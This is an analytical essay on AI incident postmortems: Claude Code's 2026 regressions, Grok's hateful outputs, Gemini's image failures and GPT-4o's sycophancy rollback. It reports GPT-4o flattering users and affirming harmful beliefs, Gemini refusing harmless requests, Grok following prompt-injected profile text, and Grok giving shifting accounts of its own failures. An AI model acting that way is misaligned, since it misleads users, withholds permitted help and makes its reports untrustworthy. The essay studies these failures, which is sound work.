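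Some programmers thought Anthropic was drawing the wrong lesson about testing. InfoQ quoted one of them, Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests (small automatic checks of one piece of code) and by the company's plan to rely on evaluations instead. Hearn has a point about the compiler fault, which a test could have caught by comparing the approximate ranking with an exact one, if it used one of the batch sizes that failed. But no such test would have found the routing error, which arose only from how live traffic was moving. To catch errors of that kind, Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the servers that customers use.

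### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

The failures that Anthropic explained in April 2026 were in the product code, and only one was a bug in the ordinary sense. The first came from a change that made medium reasoning effort the default instead of high from March 4 to April 7. Internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort but much shorter waits on most tasks, and Anthropic judged the tradeoff worthwhile. In its postmortem, the company also states that it never intentionally degrades its models. That is consistent with this decision only if "models" means the weights, because Anthropic knew the new default made the product slightly less capable.

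The deletion bug was active from March 26 to April 10. Anthropic caches a processed copy of each conversation to avoid reprocessing the whole text at every turn. After an hour of inactivity the copy has expired, and the next message can use much more of the user's allowance. In InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, describes the extreme case of a user who returns to a 900,000-token conversation and uses a large part of their allowance on one message. Engineers meant to reduce this usage by deleting old reasoning once, when the user returned. Because of the bug, the system kept only the latest block of reasoning on every later request too. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn was lost. Claude kept editing files without any record of why it had chosen those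 edits.

The same bug probably explains why users complained that their usage limits ran out too quickly, which had seemed a separate problem. Each deletion changed the conversation, so it no longer matched the stored copy and the system had to process the text again. Anthropic presents this explanation as a belief, not a finding. But a mechanism that explains both the forgetfulness and the usage complaints is better evidence than matching dates. If the explanation is right, people who never left a session idle for an hour should have had neither problem, and Anthropic could have published that check.

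Reviewers, automated tests and the company's own staff all missed the bug. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to find. One ran only on internal servers. The other changed how the tool displays reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. The company later had Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it was also given the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not find it.

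The third change was the length limit, which was in the system prompt from April 16 to 20. Anthropic ran line-by-line ablations of the prompt, as xAI had done for its Grok chatbot the year before, and found the 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Because this test isolated the limit, it is stronger evidence than the dates alone. But it measured the limit's effect only within that prompt. Other changes to the prompt contributed to the harm, so testing the limit in an older prompt might have found no effect.

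### How many trials it takes to see a 3% drop

Anthropic had tested the length limit for weeks without finding a problem, and some arithmetic makes that less surprising. Suppose Claude solves 70% of a set of programming tasks under the old prompt and 67% under the new one. Results vary by luck, so a tester needs enough trials to separate a real difference from noise. The usual standard accepts a 5% risk of announcing a difference that does not exist and asks for an 80% chance of finding one that does, which is called 80% power. The number of trials for each version is then approximately

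n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen risk and power. With 0.70 and 0.67, the bracket is 0.4311 and the denominator 0.0009, so each version needs about 3,750 trials. With only 500 trials each, the tester would detect the drop about one time in six.

Anthropic does not state whether its 3% is relative or in percentage points. A three-point drop would take a score of 70% to 67%, while a relative drop of 3% would take it to 67.9%, and a tester would need about 7,600 trials per version to detect that smaller drop. Running the same tasks under both prompts takes fewer trials. If the two versions gave different results on only a tenth of the tasks, fewer than 900 tasks would be enough to detect a three-point drop. But a model's answers vary from run to run even under one prompt, so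 the share of differing results may well be higher.

The company does not give the number of trials either, or say how many lines and evaluations it tried before one showed a drop. The larger the search, the more false alarms it produces. If the company had tested 30 lines on each of 20 evaluations, it would have made 600 comparisons. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, chance alone would produce a drop in about 15 of them for one model. It would produce a drop for both models in the same comparison less than once on average, if their errors were independent. The agreement between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 is therefore the best reason to believe the result.

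The formula also shows that an average score was unlikely to reveal the 2025 routing error. Suppose that a misrouted request succeeded 50% of the time instead of 70%. When 0.8% of requests were misrouted, the overall success rate would have fallen by 0.16 points, and a tester sampling live traffic would have needed about 1.3 million trials on each side of the comparison to detect the drop. In the worst hour, the rate would have fallen by 3.2 points, which would have taken about 3,300 trials per side to detect. Counting misrouted requests in the server logs would have been far easier.

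A single customer would find a three-point drop harder to detect than the tester would. A programmer who gives Claude 30 tasks a day would need about four months on each version. So if the evaluation measured the length limit's effect correctly, the effect was too small for most people to notice in four days. The limit may have done more harm in real projects than in the evaluation, or the complaints from those days may have had another source, such as Opus 4.7 itself, which Anthropic released with the new instruction on April 16.

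### Six days without a known fault

Anyone with the right records could test Anthropic's explanation. None of the three faults was active between April 10, when engineers fixed the deletion bug, and April 16, when they added the length limit. If the three changes were the whole cause, new problems should have become less common during those six days and more common again afterward.

The April 10 fix shipped in Claude Code 2.1.101, so anyone who had not installed that version still had the bug. This makes the expected dip in complaints less sharp, but it also allows a comparison between versions, since performance should have improved for users of the new version and not for users of older ones. That comparison would be more reliable than a daily count of complaints, because people on every version complain more when a problem is in the news.

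Press coverage from that week does not establish whether Claude was still failing in new sessions. Fortune (2026) reported on April 14 that many developers were seeing more mistakes and ignored instructions, and Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) described similar complaints on April 16. Both articles covered experiences that had built up over weeks, so they show only that users were still upset.

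The days after April 20 offer another test, because Anthropic says it had resolved all three issues by then. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a user who welcomed the postmortem but had found the tool "barely usable" in the previous couple of days, though one person's experience proves little. Anthropic could have made a stronger case with figures by date and version, such as how often users interrupted Claude or undid its edits, but it published none with the postmortem.

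### An audit from one developer's logs

The most detailed outside evidence came before the postmortem. According to The Cryptonomist (2026), Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in chipmaker AMD's AI group, filed a complaint about Claude Code on April 2. She posted it on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. InfoQ describes the complaint as an independent audit of 6,852 session files, 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls (actions such as reading or editing a file).

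*Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, by the GitHub user benvanik (2026), gives the same totals and explains where they came from. The files recorded his own work on four projects between January 30 and April 1. The audit was independent of Anthropic, but it covered only one demanding developer, and Claude Opus 4.6, the model under suspicion, did the analysis.

| Measure | January 30 to February 12 | February 13 to March 7 | March 8 to 23 | March 24 to April 1 |
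|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files read for each edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 | Not given |
| Edits to a file Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% | Not given |
| Visible self-corrections per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 | 26.6 |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 11.4 |

Parts of the audit fit Anthropic's account well. Interruptions tripled after the first week of March, when the lower effort setting was new, and nearly doubled again in the period when the deletion bug arrived. A model that keeps losing its own reasoning might contradict itself and need to be interrupted more often. InfoQ concluded that the symptoms in the audit closely match the three causes.

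The changes on Anthropic's list cannot explain the decline in February, which came before the first of them. The number of files Claude read for each edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of February 16, more than two weeks before that first change. The analysis also estimated the length of each block of reasoning from the size of a field attached to it. By this estimate, the typical block had shrunk from about 2,200 characters to about 720 by late February. It was about 560 characters in the first days of March and little different after March 12, at about 600. If the estimate is right, this developer lost most of Claude's reasoning before the effort setting changed, and little or none because of that change.

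The audit's own explanation has the same difficulty. It blamed a change that hid Claude's reasoning from users, which Anthropic introduced in stages between March 5 and 12. According to VentureBeat, Cherny replied that the change affected only the display, not the reasoning itself. The audit's figures support him, since they suggest the reasoning had shrunk before Anthropic began to hide it.

It is harder to say what happened in February. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code that month, so the developer may have been comparing two models. His work was also changing. He ran one to three sessions at a time in February and more than five, across ten projects, in early March. Requests to Claude rose from 1,498 to 119,341 in a month, while he typed about as many prompts as before. The reading measure also varies with the kind of work. It fell from 21.8 to 6.3 between the first two weeks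 of the data, both of which he counted as good. One of the most quoted results is that a script for catching Claude's excuses fired 173 times after March 8 and never before. He had written the script in response to those excuses, so the result means little unless he also ran it over the older sessions.

Cherny suggested another possible cause on the forum Hacker News, where he posts as bcherny. He examined five transcripts from a user who had reported invented facts. The user had been at high effort throughout, so the default effort setting could not have caused the errors. Claude Code also has a feature called adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how much to reason at each turn. The model had produced no reasoning on the turns with invented facts, while the turns with long reasoning were correct. Cherny suggested a setting that switches the feature off. One user who tried it reported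 a huge improvement, and another soon got poor results again. This is concentration evidence from five transcripts, and harder questions might have caused both the short reasoning and the errors. Anthropic's engineers investigated the possibility, but the postmortem does not mention it. The three published causes may therefore be correct and still leave some of the complaints unexplained.

### What users still doubted

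Willison (2026) accepted Anthropic's account and concluded that the models were not to blame. Others had lost patience by then, and Anthropic's earlier, inadequate explanations made the correct one harder to accept. For weeks the company had implied that nothing was wrong, and then that some changes were for users' benefit. Nolan reports that customers felt "gaslit".

Some doubts concern whether the repairs were complete. InfoQ reports that a user found that the system prompt still contained instructions to be brief after Anthropic had announced their removal, and got better work from Claude with a script to counteract them. InfoQ took the improvement as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but that support is limited because the script targeted five habits at once and the user blamed some of them on training. Other users noticed that Claude Code passed tasks to Haiku, a smaller and cheaper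 model, more often than they expected, which they could see only in a detailed log. In such a case, Anthropic could truthfully say that it had not changed Opus even though a different model did part of the work.

The larger suspicion was that Anthropic was short of computing capacity and had rationed it. All three changes reduced the amount of text that Claude had to read or write. The audit gave the suspicion weak support, since estimated reasoning in March was lowest at 7 p.m. Pacific time, when many Americans are online. But estimated reasoning was also lower outside working hours than during them, which does not fit well with the idea that demand during the working day was the cause, and some of the hourly figures are based on very few blocks. Anthropic told Axios that the lower effort setting had nothing to do with capacity, and told Fortune that demand had stretched its infrastructure.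 Orosz (2026) was still asking about capacity in May, in *Did capacity shortages turn Anthropic hostile to devs?*

A shortage would explain why engineers were trimming idle sessions, and the deletion bug would still explain why Claude forgot things. Anthropic's promised repairs (broader tests for every change to the prompt, slower releases, more staff on the public version) should help it notice when a saving does harm, but they would not reduce the pressure a shortage creates to look for savings.

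## Instructions and tuning as causes: Grok and Google's image generator

In July 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI blamed three lines of instructions for antisemitic posts by its chatbot Grok, which answers people who tag it on the social network X. On July 8, Grok named Hitler as the man to deal with "anti-white hate" and called itself "MechaHitler". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) also describes a thread in which Grok responded to the surname of an account called Steinberg with a string of antisemitic stereotypes.

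### Sixteen hours in July

xAI explained itself on the night of July 11. *Groks instructies*, a Dutch web page, keeps a full copy of the statement, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes much of it. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, engineers updated some code "upstream" of the bot. The update unexpectedly added eleven old instructions, which the company had retired, to the text the model received. Most of them look harmless. One banned links, for example, and another told Grok never to promise users that it would do something. Staff noticed the posts the next morning and switched the bot off at 3:13 p.m., sixteen hours after the update.

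xAI then ran ablations to find out which instructions had done the damage, and named three. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and the last to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these lines made Grok go along with earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have answered responsibly or refused. The company deleted all eleven lines and tested the bot again on simulations of the threads that had set it off.

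### What the ablations show

If xAI ran the ablations properly, they support the claim that the three lines caused the hateful replies, at least for this model in these threads. That is better evidence than anything reporters had that week. But xAI published no figures, so outsiders don't know how many threads it tested or how often the replies were hateful with and without each line. It also didn't explain whether any one of the lines was enough to cause the problem or whether they did harm only together. xAI didn't need to know this for the repair, because it deleted them all, but it would matter to an engineer at another company who has "keep it engaging" in a prompt and needs to know whether that line is risky by itself.

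xAI says the lines did harm because Grok mirrored the thread it was replying to. If so, the same lines should produce hateful replies in hateful threads and ordinary replies elsewhere, which the company could have tested on posts about football. Some of the July 8 threads fit this explanation, since NPR reports that neo-Nazi accounts were goading the bot. But Engadget notes that some replies contained Nazi references nobody had asked for. The line about giving offence may explain those. They may also have been less spontaneous than they looked, because a message to Grok can carry invisible instructions that a screenshot does not show, as the blogger thezvi points out in *No, Grok, No*.

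xAI also made a broader claim, that the root cause was "independent of the underlying language model". This is reasonable if it means that nobody changed the weights on July 7. It does not follow that the model played no part. The table gives invented rates of hateful replies for Grok and for a second model that is harder to provoke.

| Model | Without the three lines | With the three lines |
|---|---|---|
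| Grok | 0.1% | 10% |
| A model that is harder to provoke | 0.1% | 0.1% |

In Grok the lines raise the rate by 9.9 percentage points, and in the other model they have no effect. xAI could have stopped the failure by deleting the lines or by changing the model, so both the lines and the model pass the but-for test. If the cause were independent of the model, the lines would have the same effect in both rows. Ablating a prompt compares the two columns within one row, so it cannot show whether the effect depends on the model.

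The same instructions sometimes have very different effects in different models. In *System Prompts 2025*, Gwern describes a user who complained that Claude could not manage even simple copyediting. He had pasted in an old prompt written for ChatGPT, and it made Claude say almost nothing. This is only one anecdote, about a much more mundane fault, but a comparable test of Grok's instructions would be easy. xAI published the eleven lines, so anyone can give them to another company's model along with a hostile thread.

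No other service that used a Grok model was affected, which supports the company's account, and thezvi passes on reports that the private version of Grok behaved normally. So the model alone probably didn't cause the failure. But comparing the public and private versions doesn't isolate the effect of the three lines, because private conversations also lack the public thread and may have run on a different version of the model.

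### The change that reporters noticed

Reporters had suspected another instruction, which xAI added to Grok's public system prompt over the weekend before the failure. It told the bot to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) and NPR both link this edit to the posts. xAI removed the line about political correctness on July 8, the day it switched the bot off. It also deleted the eleven old lines before the bot returned to normal service, so we cannot tell which removal mattered from the fact that the posts stopped.

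Several outsiders doubted that one mild sentence could have had such a large effect. Solomon Messing, a research professor at New York University, said in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that a change in training was a more likely cause. thezvi was very confident that the sentence would not have had this effect in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. He also quoted Wyatt Walls, who had noticed a larger edit to the prompt that removed warnings to be careful with X posts and search results. Messing and thezvi both commented before xAI disclosed the eleven lines, so their doubts are weak evidence against its account.

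They do point out that xAI did not say which model was running on July 8, or whether it had recently been trained further. *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* reports Walls's suspicion that X was already using Grok 4, which xAI announced that week. The evidence is thin. Grok had answered a question about Jeffrey Epstein in the first person, as though it were Musk, and Grok 4 turned out to look up Musk's opinions before giving its own. Goedecke had a simpler guess about the Epstein answer, that the prompt told Grok to respond as Musk would. Still, in its first statement, on July 8, xAI spoke of updating the model "where training could be improved", which suggests that the model itself may have been part of the cause.

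The order of events is a better test of xAI's account. One of thezvi's milder examples is a conversation in which Grok told a user that Jewish executives dominate the big film studios and that critics link this to "subversive" themes. thezvi places it before the worst posts but gives no time. If Grok wrote it before 11 p.m. on July 7, the old instructions cannot have caused it, and xAI's account explains only the last and worst part of the change. Anyone with timestamped copies of the posts could check.

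The prompt that xAI published in May already instructed Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media, according to Newsday. The same instruction is among the eleven that came back in July, so at least part of the old set was in use that spring. If the three harmful lines were also in use then, something else must have changed before July, perhaps the model or the rest of the prompt. xAI could find out by giving the old lines to the old model. This would test its claim that the cause was "independent" of the model better than anything in its statement does.

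The public line also came back. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* quotes the prompt published after the repair, which still encouraged politically incorrect claims if Grok had empirical evidence for them. Reporters describe different kinds of failures after that, so the line was probably not enough by itself to cause the original one. But Grok 4 had come out in the meantime, and the line may have been enough in the earlier model.

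The New York Times came closest to an outside reproduction, in an analysis described in The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Reporters used Grok's programming interface to run it with system prompts that xAI had used on different dates, and asked it 41 political questions from NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago. With the May 16 prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the July 6 prompt, it answered that the data suggested the left. A version of Grok without the editorial instructions was much more neutral. This is good evidence that the prompts changed Grok's political answers, because the reporters varied the prompt deliberately. They do not appear to have tried to recreate the posts about Hitler, and their method could not have shown what hidden instructions did on X.

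Their results also show that an instruction's effect is hard to predict from its wording. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes a passage reporting that by July 11 more than half of the answers had moved to the right, but about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. If that means 22 answers moved right and 14 moved left, at least that many would move right by chance about one time in eight, assuming each was equally likely to move either way. The split by subject, with answers on government and the economy moving right, is more convincing than the total.

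### Other failures, other explanations

By July, xAI had blamed Grok's instructions twice that year. In February, users found that the prompt told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports co-founder Igor Babuschkin's explanation that an employee who had come from OpenAI, and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", added the line without asking anyone. Babuschkin thought the episode showed that the system worked, since users could read the prompt and the company had reverted the change at once. The line told Grok to do exactly what users saw it do, so no ablation was needed to find the cause.

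In May, Grok began to answer questions about baseball salaries and the names of streaming services with remarks on "white genocide" in South Africa. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that, according to xAI, someone bypassed the company's review process at about 3:15 a.m. on May 14 and changed the prompt to direct a particular response on a political topic. CNBC got the same replies from Grok, which confirmed the behaviour but not its cause. It is less clear why an instruction on one topic affected answers about baseball. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About White Genocide?* quotes Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech, who spoke before xAI had given an explanation. He said that models can act unpredictably on hidden instructions, especially when these conflict with other instructions from the platform or the user, and that if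 a hidden instruction was responsible, xAI had not tested it enough.

Grok also expressed doubt that month that the Nazis had killed six million Jews. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that the company attributed this to the same unauthorised change, but The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI had not clarified the matter. The published instruction to be "extremely skeptical" of mainstream authority is at least as plausible a cause, since Grok used the word "skeptical" about the number killed. Removing that line and asking the question a few hundred times would have tested this.

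After the May incident, xAI promised to publish its prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Those measures protect the text of the prompt. The July failure came from a code update that added more text to the prompt, and xAI has never called that update unauthorised. Reporters who read the public prompt in July suspected the weekend's edits because they could not see the eleven lines that the code had added.

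Each of xAI's three explanations may be true, but the first two did badly as predictions that the trouble would not come back. Suppose a company with sound procedures has a serious failure of this kind once every two years on average. Its chance of having three or more in the four and a half months from late February to early July would be about one in a thousand. This figure overstates how unlikely the three failures were, because Grok answers in public, where failures are unusually visible, and because people study xAI for having had three of them. Even so, it seems more likely that the incidents had a condition in common than that xAI was unlucky.

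The most likely cause is that a change could reach everyone on X before anyone had tested the whole bot with it. In its July statement, xAI described tests for new models and for changes to the bot, but did not say whether the July 7 update went through them. Either the tests missed the fault, or the update was not tested and xAI needs to explain why. Blaming a newcomer's grasp of the culture, as Babuschkin did in February, does not address whether changes were tested, and it resembles the convenient causes that Peerally and colleagues found in hospitals.

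Haste may have been another condition. When Grok told a user that the greatest threat to Western civilisation was misinformation, Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to low fertility rates, as Here & Now (2025) recounts. Editing a chatbot's opinions overnight leaves little time to see what else has changed. Somebody at xAI also deliberately wrote the instruction not to fear offending people, and somebody later retired it. The July statement explains how the instruction came back but not why it was retired. If xAI had retired it for causing trouble, the company already knew of the danger.

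Within days of saying that the July failure was independent of the model, xAI gave an explanation that depended on how Grok 4 behaved. Willison quotes the company's account of two faults. When asked for its surname, Grok 4 searched the web, because it has none, and found the joke about "MechaHitler". When asked what it thought, it reasoned that it was made by xAI, so it searched for the opinions of the company or Musk. xAI edited the prompt as a first repair. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) adds that the company was also preparing "a fix to the underlying model", and that Grok had no official instruction to follow Musk.

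More recent explanations have tended to blame users, or have come from Grok itself. When Grok absurdly praised Musk in November 2025, Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning that people had goaded it. The Daily Beast's *Musk Makes His Hitler-Loving Chatbot Praise Him as a Handsome Genius* reports that many of the prompts were open-ended. In August 2026, users got Grok to repeat text from their own profiles that falsely accused Musk and called for his assassination. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) reports that Grok blamed prompt injection, in which a model treats outside text as an instruction. That is plausible, since the words came from users' profiles, and it closely resembles the susceptibility to other people's posts that xAI claimed to have removed in 2025 by rebuilding the system.

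Grok's own explanations add nothing to the evidence, however, because a chatbot has no special access to its weights or the company's logs and writes an explanation the same way it writes any other text. Grok first called the posts of July 8, 2025 "pure satire", then attributed them to an error by "an earlier model iteration", and, after xAI published its statement, to deprecated code. Later in August 2026, when some users received paragraphs of gibberish, the Grok account called it a rare, temporary glitch, which describes the symptom but doesn't identify a cause. Сизов (2026), in *Grok продовжує надсилати користувачам нісенітниці*, reports that xAI did not respond to a request for comment.

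### Google's two causes

Google's February 2024 explanation of its image generator's failure is less detailed than any of xAI's longer statements. Google had added image generation to its Gemini chatbot three weeks earlier. Users soon posted pictures of a Black American founding father and of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era Germany, and Google stopped Gemini from making any images of people. The Associated Press could not verify which prompts had produced the pictures.

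In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), the senior vice president responsible, gave two causes for the feature's failures. First, Google had tuned it to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players probably does not want them all to be of one ethnicity, but the tuning failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong, such as "a white veterinarian with a dog" or a scene from a particular period. Second, the model had "over time" become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

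The account of the tuning is believable. If it is right, the errors should be concentrated in requests that specify or imply who the people are. Google could have supported it, for example by counting how often Gemini ignored a stated ethnicity with and without the tuning, but Raghavan gave no numbers. The remark about caution mostly restates users' complaints rather than giving a cause, because a model that refuses too much is over-cautious by definition. "Over time" is also puzzling, since a model's weights do not change by themselves once training has finished. Either the caution grew during development, or Google changed something after the launch. AP, which called the account a "partial explanation", ran its own tests that day and found that Gemini would not draw the Arab Spring, the George Floyd protests or Tiananmen Square. The tests confirmed that Gemini was refusing requests but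 did not show why.

Raghavan did not say what Google had tuned, either. The feature used an image model called Imagen 2, which users reached through the Gemini app. "Tuning" could mean further training of Imagen 2 or of the language model that handles the request, a line in a system prompt, or code that edits the request. NPR wrote in *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* that Google had "fine-tuned" the generator, which would put the cause in the weights, but Raghavan said only "tuned".

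Many outsiders suspected that Gemini was changing users' requests before they reached the image model. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's AI ethics team, suggested to the Washington Post that Gemini might be adding terms for ethnicity to prompts without showing users, so that "a chef" would reach the image model as a chef of some particular background. This would explain the pictures of the founding fathers, because code that adds such words to every request does so whatever the historical period. Further training could produce the same pictures, though, if it rewarded variety and its examples included few historical scenes. Users couldn't tell which was the cause because they saw only the finished picture, but an engineer at Google could have found out in minutes by reading the text that reached Imagen 2, or by sending it the user's original words and comparing the results.

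The difference matters for the repair, because Google could have added an exception for history to code or a prompt the same day, but could not have changed the weights that quickly. In a memo that NPR reviewed, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff to expect structural changes, new product guidelines, a better launch process, and more evaluations and red teaming. These mostly address the failure to notice the problem before release. Pichai hoped to relaunch within weeks, but Google did not begin to restore images of people until late August 2024, and by then it had replaced Imagen 2 with Imagen 3. Because the model and the procedures had both changed, nobody could tell from better pictures which of the causes Raghavan gave was right.

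## Several training changes acting together: the GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o because the newer one was sycophantic, meaning it tended to tell users what they wanted to hear even when it was false or bad for them. This gave OpenAI a cleaner before-and-after comparison than Google had with its image generator.

### Five days in April

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users complained immediately. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), describes a user who jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" and got the reply that the idea "has potential". *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a more worrying case, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated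 hunger and received them.

The company watched the reactions over the weekend. It edited the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, and started the rollback on Monday. It published a short statement on April 29, according to VentureBeat (2025), and its longer postmortem on May 2.

### One cause, then several

OpenAI's short statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave a single cause without hedging. The company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Three days later, OpenAI gave several causes, with less certainty. The update had combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, "among others". Each had looked beneficial alone, but together they had weakened the main reward signal. The two accounts are compatible if user feedback caused most of the problem, which OpenAI did not claim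 in May.

The postmortem makes some claims much more firmly than others.

| Claim in the May postmortem | How firmly OpenAI put it | Evidence it gave |
|---|---|---|
| The update made GPT-4o more sycophantic | As a fact | The reaction after release, without any rates |
| The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | As a fact | None needed, since OpenAI knows what it trained on |
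| The changes together weakened the main reward signal | "We believe" | None |
| The main signal had been holding sycophancy in check | As a fact, inside the sentence that begins "we believe" | None |
| User ratings amplified the shift | "Likely" | A general remark that ratings can favour agreeable answers |
| Each change contributed | "Early assessment", "may have" | Each had looked beneficial alone |
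| Memory makes sycophancy worse | Seen "in some cases", with no evidence of a broad effect | Unspecified cases |

The weakest inference is from "beneficial individually" to "harmful when combined". OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy, so a change looked beneficial if it improved the things the company did measure. The ratings signal could have made the model sycophantic by itself and still passed, and if the measurements included people's preferences, flattery might even have helped it pass. The results of the separate tests are therefore equally consistent with one change doing all the harm and with every change being needed.

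Of the suspected causes, memory would have been the easiest to test, at least as a product feature, because an engineer can run the same conversations with and without stored notes and doesn't need to train a model. The postmortem doesn't make clear whether OpenAI ran this test and found no broad effect, or had not yet run it. Willison, who had been suspicious of the memory feature, concluded only that it might have contributed. OpenAI also did not explain how fresher data could weaken a reward signal.

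The phrase "short-term" in OpenAI's April statement implies that people enjoy flattery at first and tire of it later, so a longer measurement would have favoured the honest model. But when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less effusive GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected that it restored the old model for paying subscribers. They may have missed its warmth rather than its flattery, though they had had months to tire of the model. OpenAI's plan to weight long-term satisfaction heavily would not help much if some people never tire of a sycophantic model.

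### What the rollback compared

The rollback case provides two of the six kinds of evidence, timing and reversal. The complaints began with the update, and OpenAI reported more balanced answers after it restored the previous version. This is good reason to blame the update as a whole, but OpenAI did not report in either of its accounts that anyone later removed the changes one at a time.

The rollback did not isolate the effect of the training changes, because OpenAI had edited the system prompt the night before. According to Fortune (2025), prompts that people had reportedly extracted before and after the rollback differed, and the older one told the model to "match the user's vibe". An instruction like that could produce flattery without any change to the weights. If OpenAI added it with the update, it is another possible cause alongside the training changes. If it was already there, the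 update still caused the change in behavior, though perhaps only in combination with the instruction. OpenAI could have quickly tested the instruction's effect by running the withdrawn model with both prompts.

Reporters also disagree about which version OpenAI restored. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* says it was from November 2024. Hill and Valentino-DeVries say in the Times that it was from late March 2025 and that OpenAI's staff called it GG. A Wall Street Journal article reprinted by To Vima also says March. March is more likely, because the Times had interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees and the company wrote of returning to the "previous" version.

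GG was also sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries quote a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, blamed more than one recent update for making ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". The company kept GG anyway because it did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and programming. The rollback therefore allows a comparison between a very sycophantic model and a somewhat less sycophantic one. That comparison can show that the April update made the sycophancy worse, but the April changes cannot explain why GPT-4o was already flattering people in March.

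The problem may have started even earlier. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) quotes a conversation from March 12, 2025, in which a user called himself "the son of man" and GPT-4o told him that it made sense. The complaint contains allegations about one man, who later attempted suicide, and his lawyers chose the passages. He had also left the memory feature on, so his earlier conversations may have shaped the answer. The dated transcript is still useful evidence, because an update released on April 24 cannot have caused an answer given six weeks earlier.

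OpenAI probably already had the models it needed for a better comparison. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers had made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes, and had tried a handful of them on users. Staff could have given all the versions the same few hundred questions and counted the flattering answers. If the versions trained on thumbs ratings flattered and the others did not, that would have been strong evidence that the ratings contributed to the flattery, obtained without training another model. But the result might have been unclear if there were only a few versions to compare and they differed in several ways at once.

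### How a reward can tip

The idea that several changes weakened the main signal is at least coherent, and some invented numbers show how it could work. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. Feedback has a weight of w and the main signal has the rest, 1 − w. The totals are:

honest: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

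flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The flattering answer has the higher total score when 0.6w is greater than 0.2, that is, when w is greater than one third, even though the main signal still scores the honest answer higher.

Which answer wins is only part of the matter, since training shifts probabilities and does not simply pick a winner. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from people's preferences. In their model, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Here r is the answer's reward, and β measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. With only two possible answers, this gives:

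new odds of flattery = old odds × e^(β × (flattering total − honest total))

If the model flatters 20% of the time before this training, the invented scores lead to the following results.

| Weight on feedback | Honest total | Flattering total | Flattery after light training (β = 10) | Flattery after hard training (β = 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 3% | Almost none |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 10% | 0.5% |
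| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 17% | 8% |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 27% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 40% | 97% |

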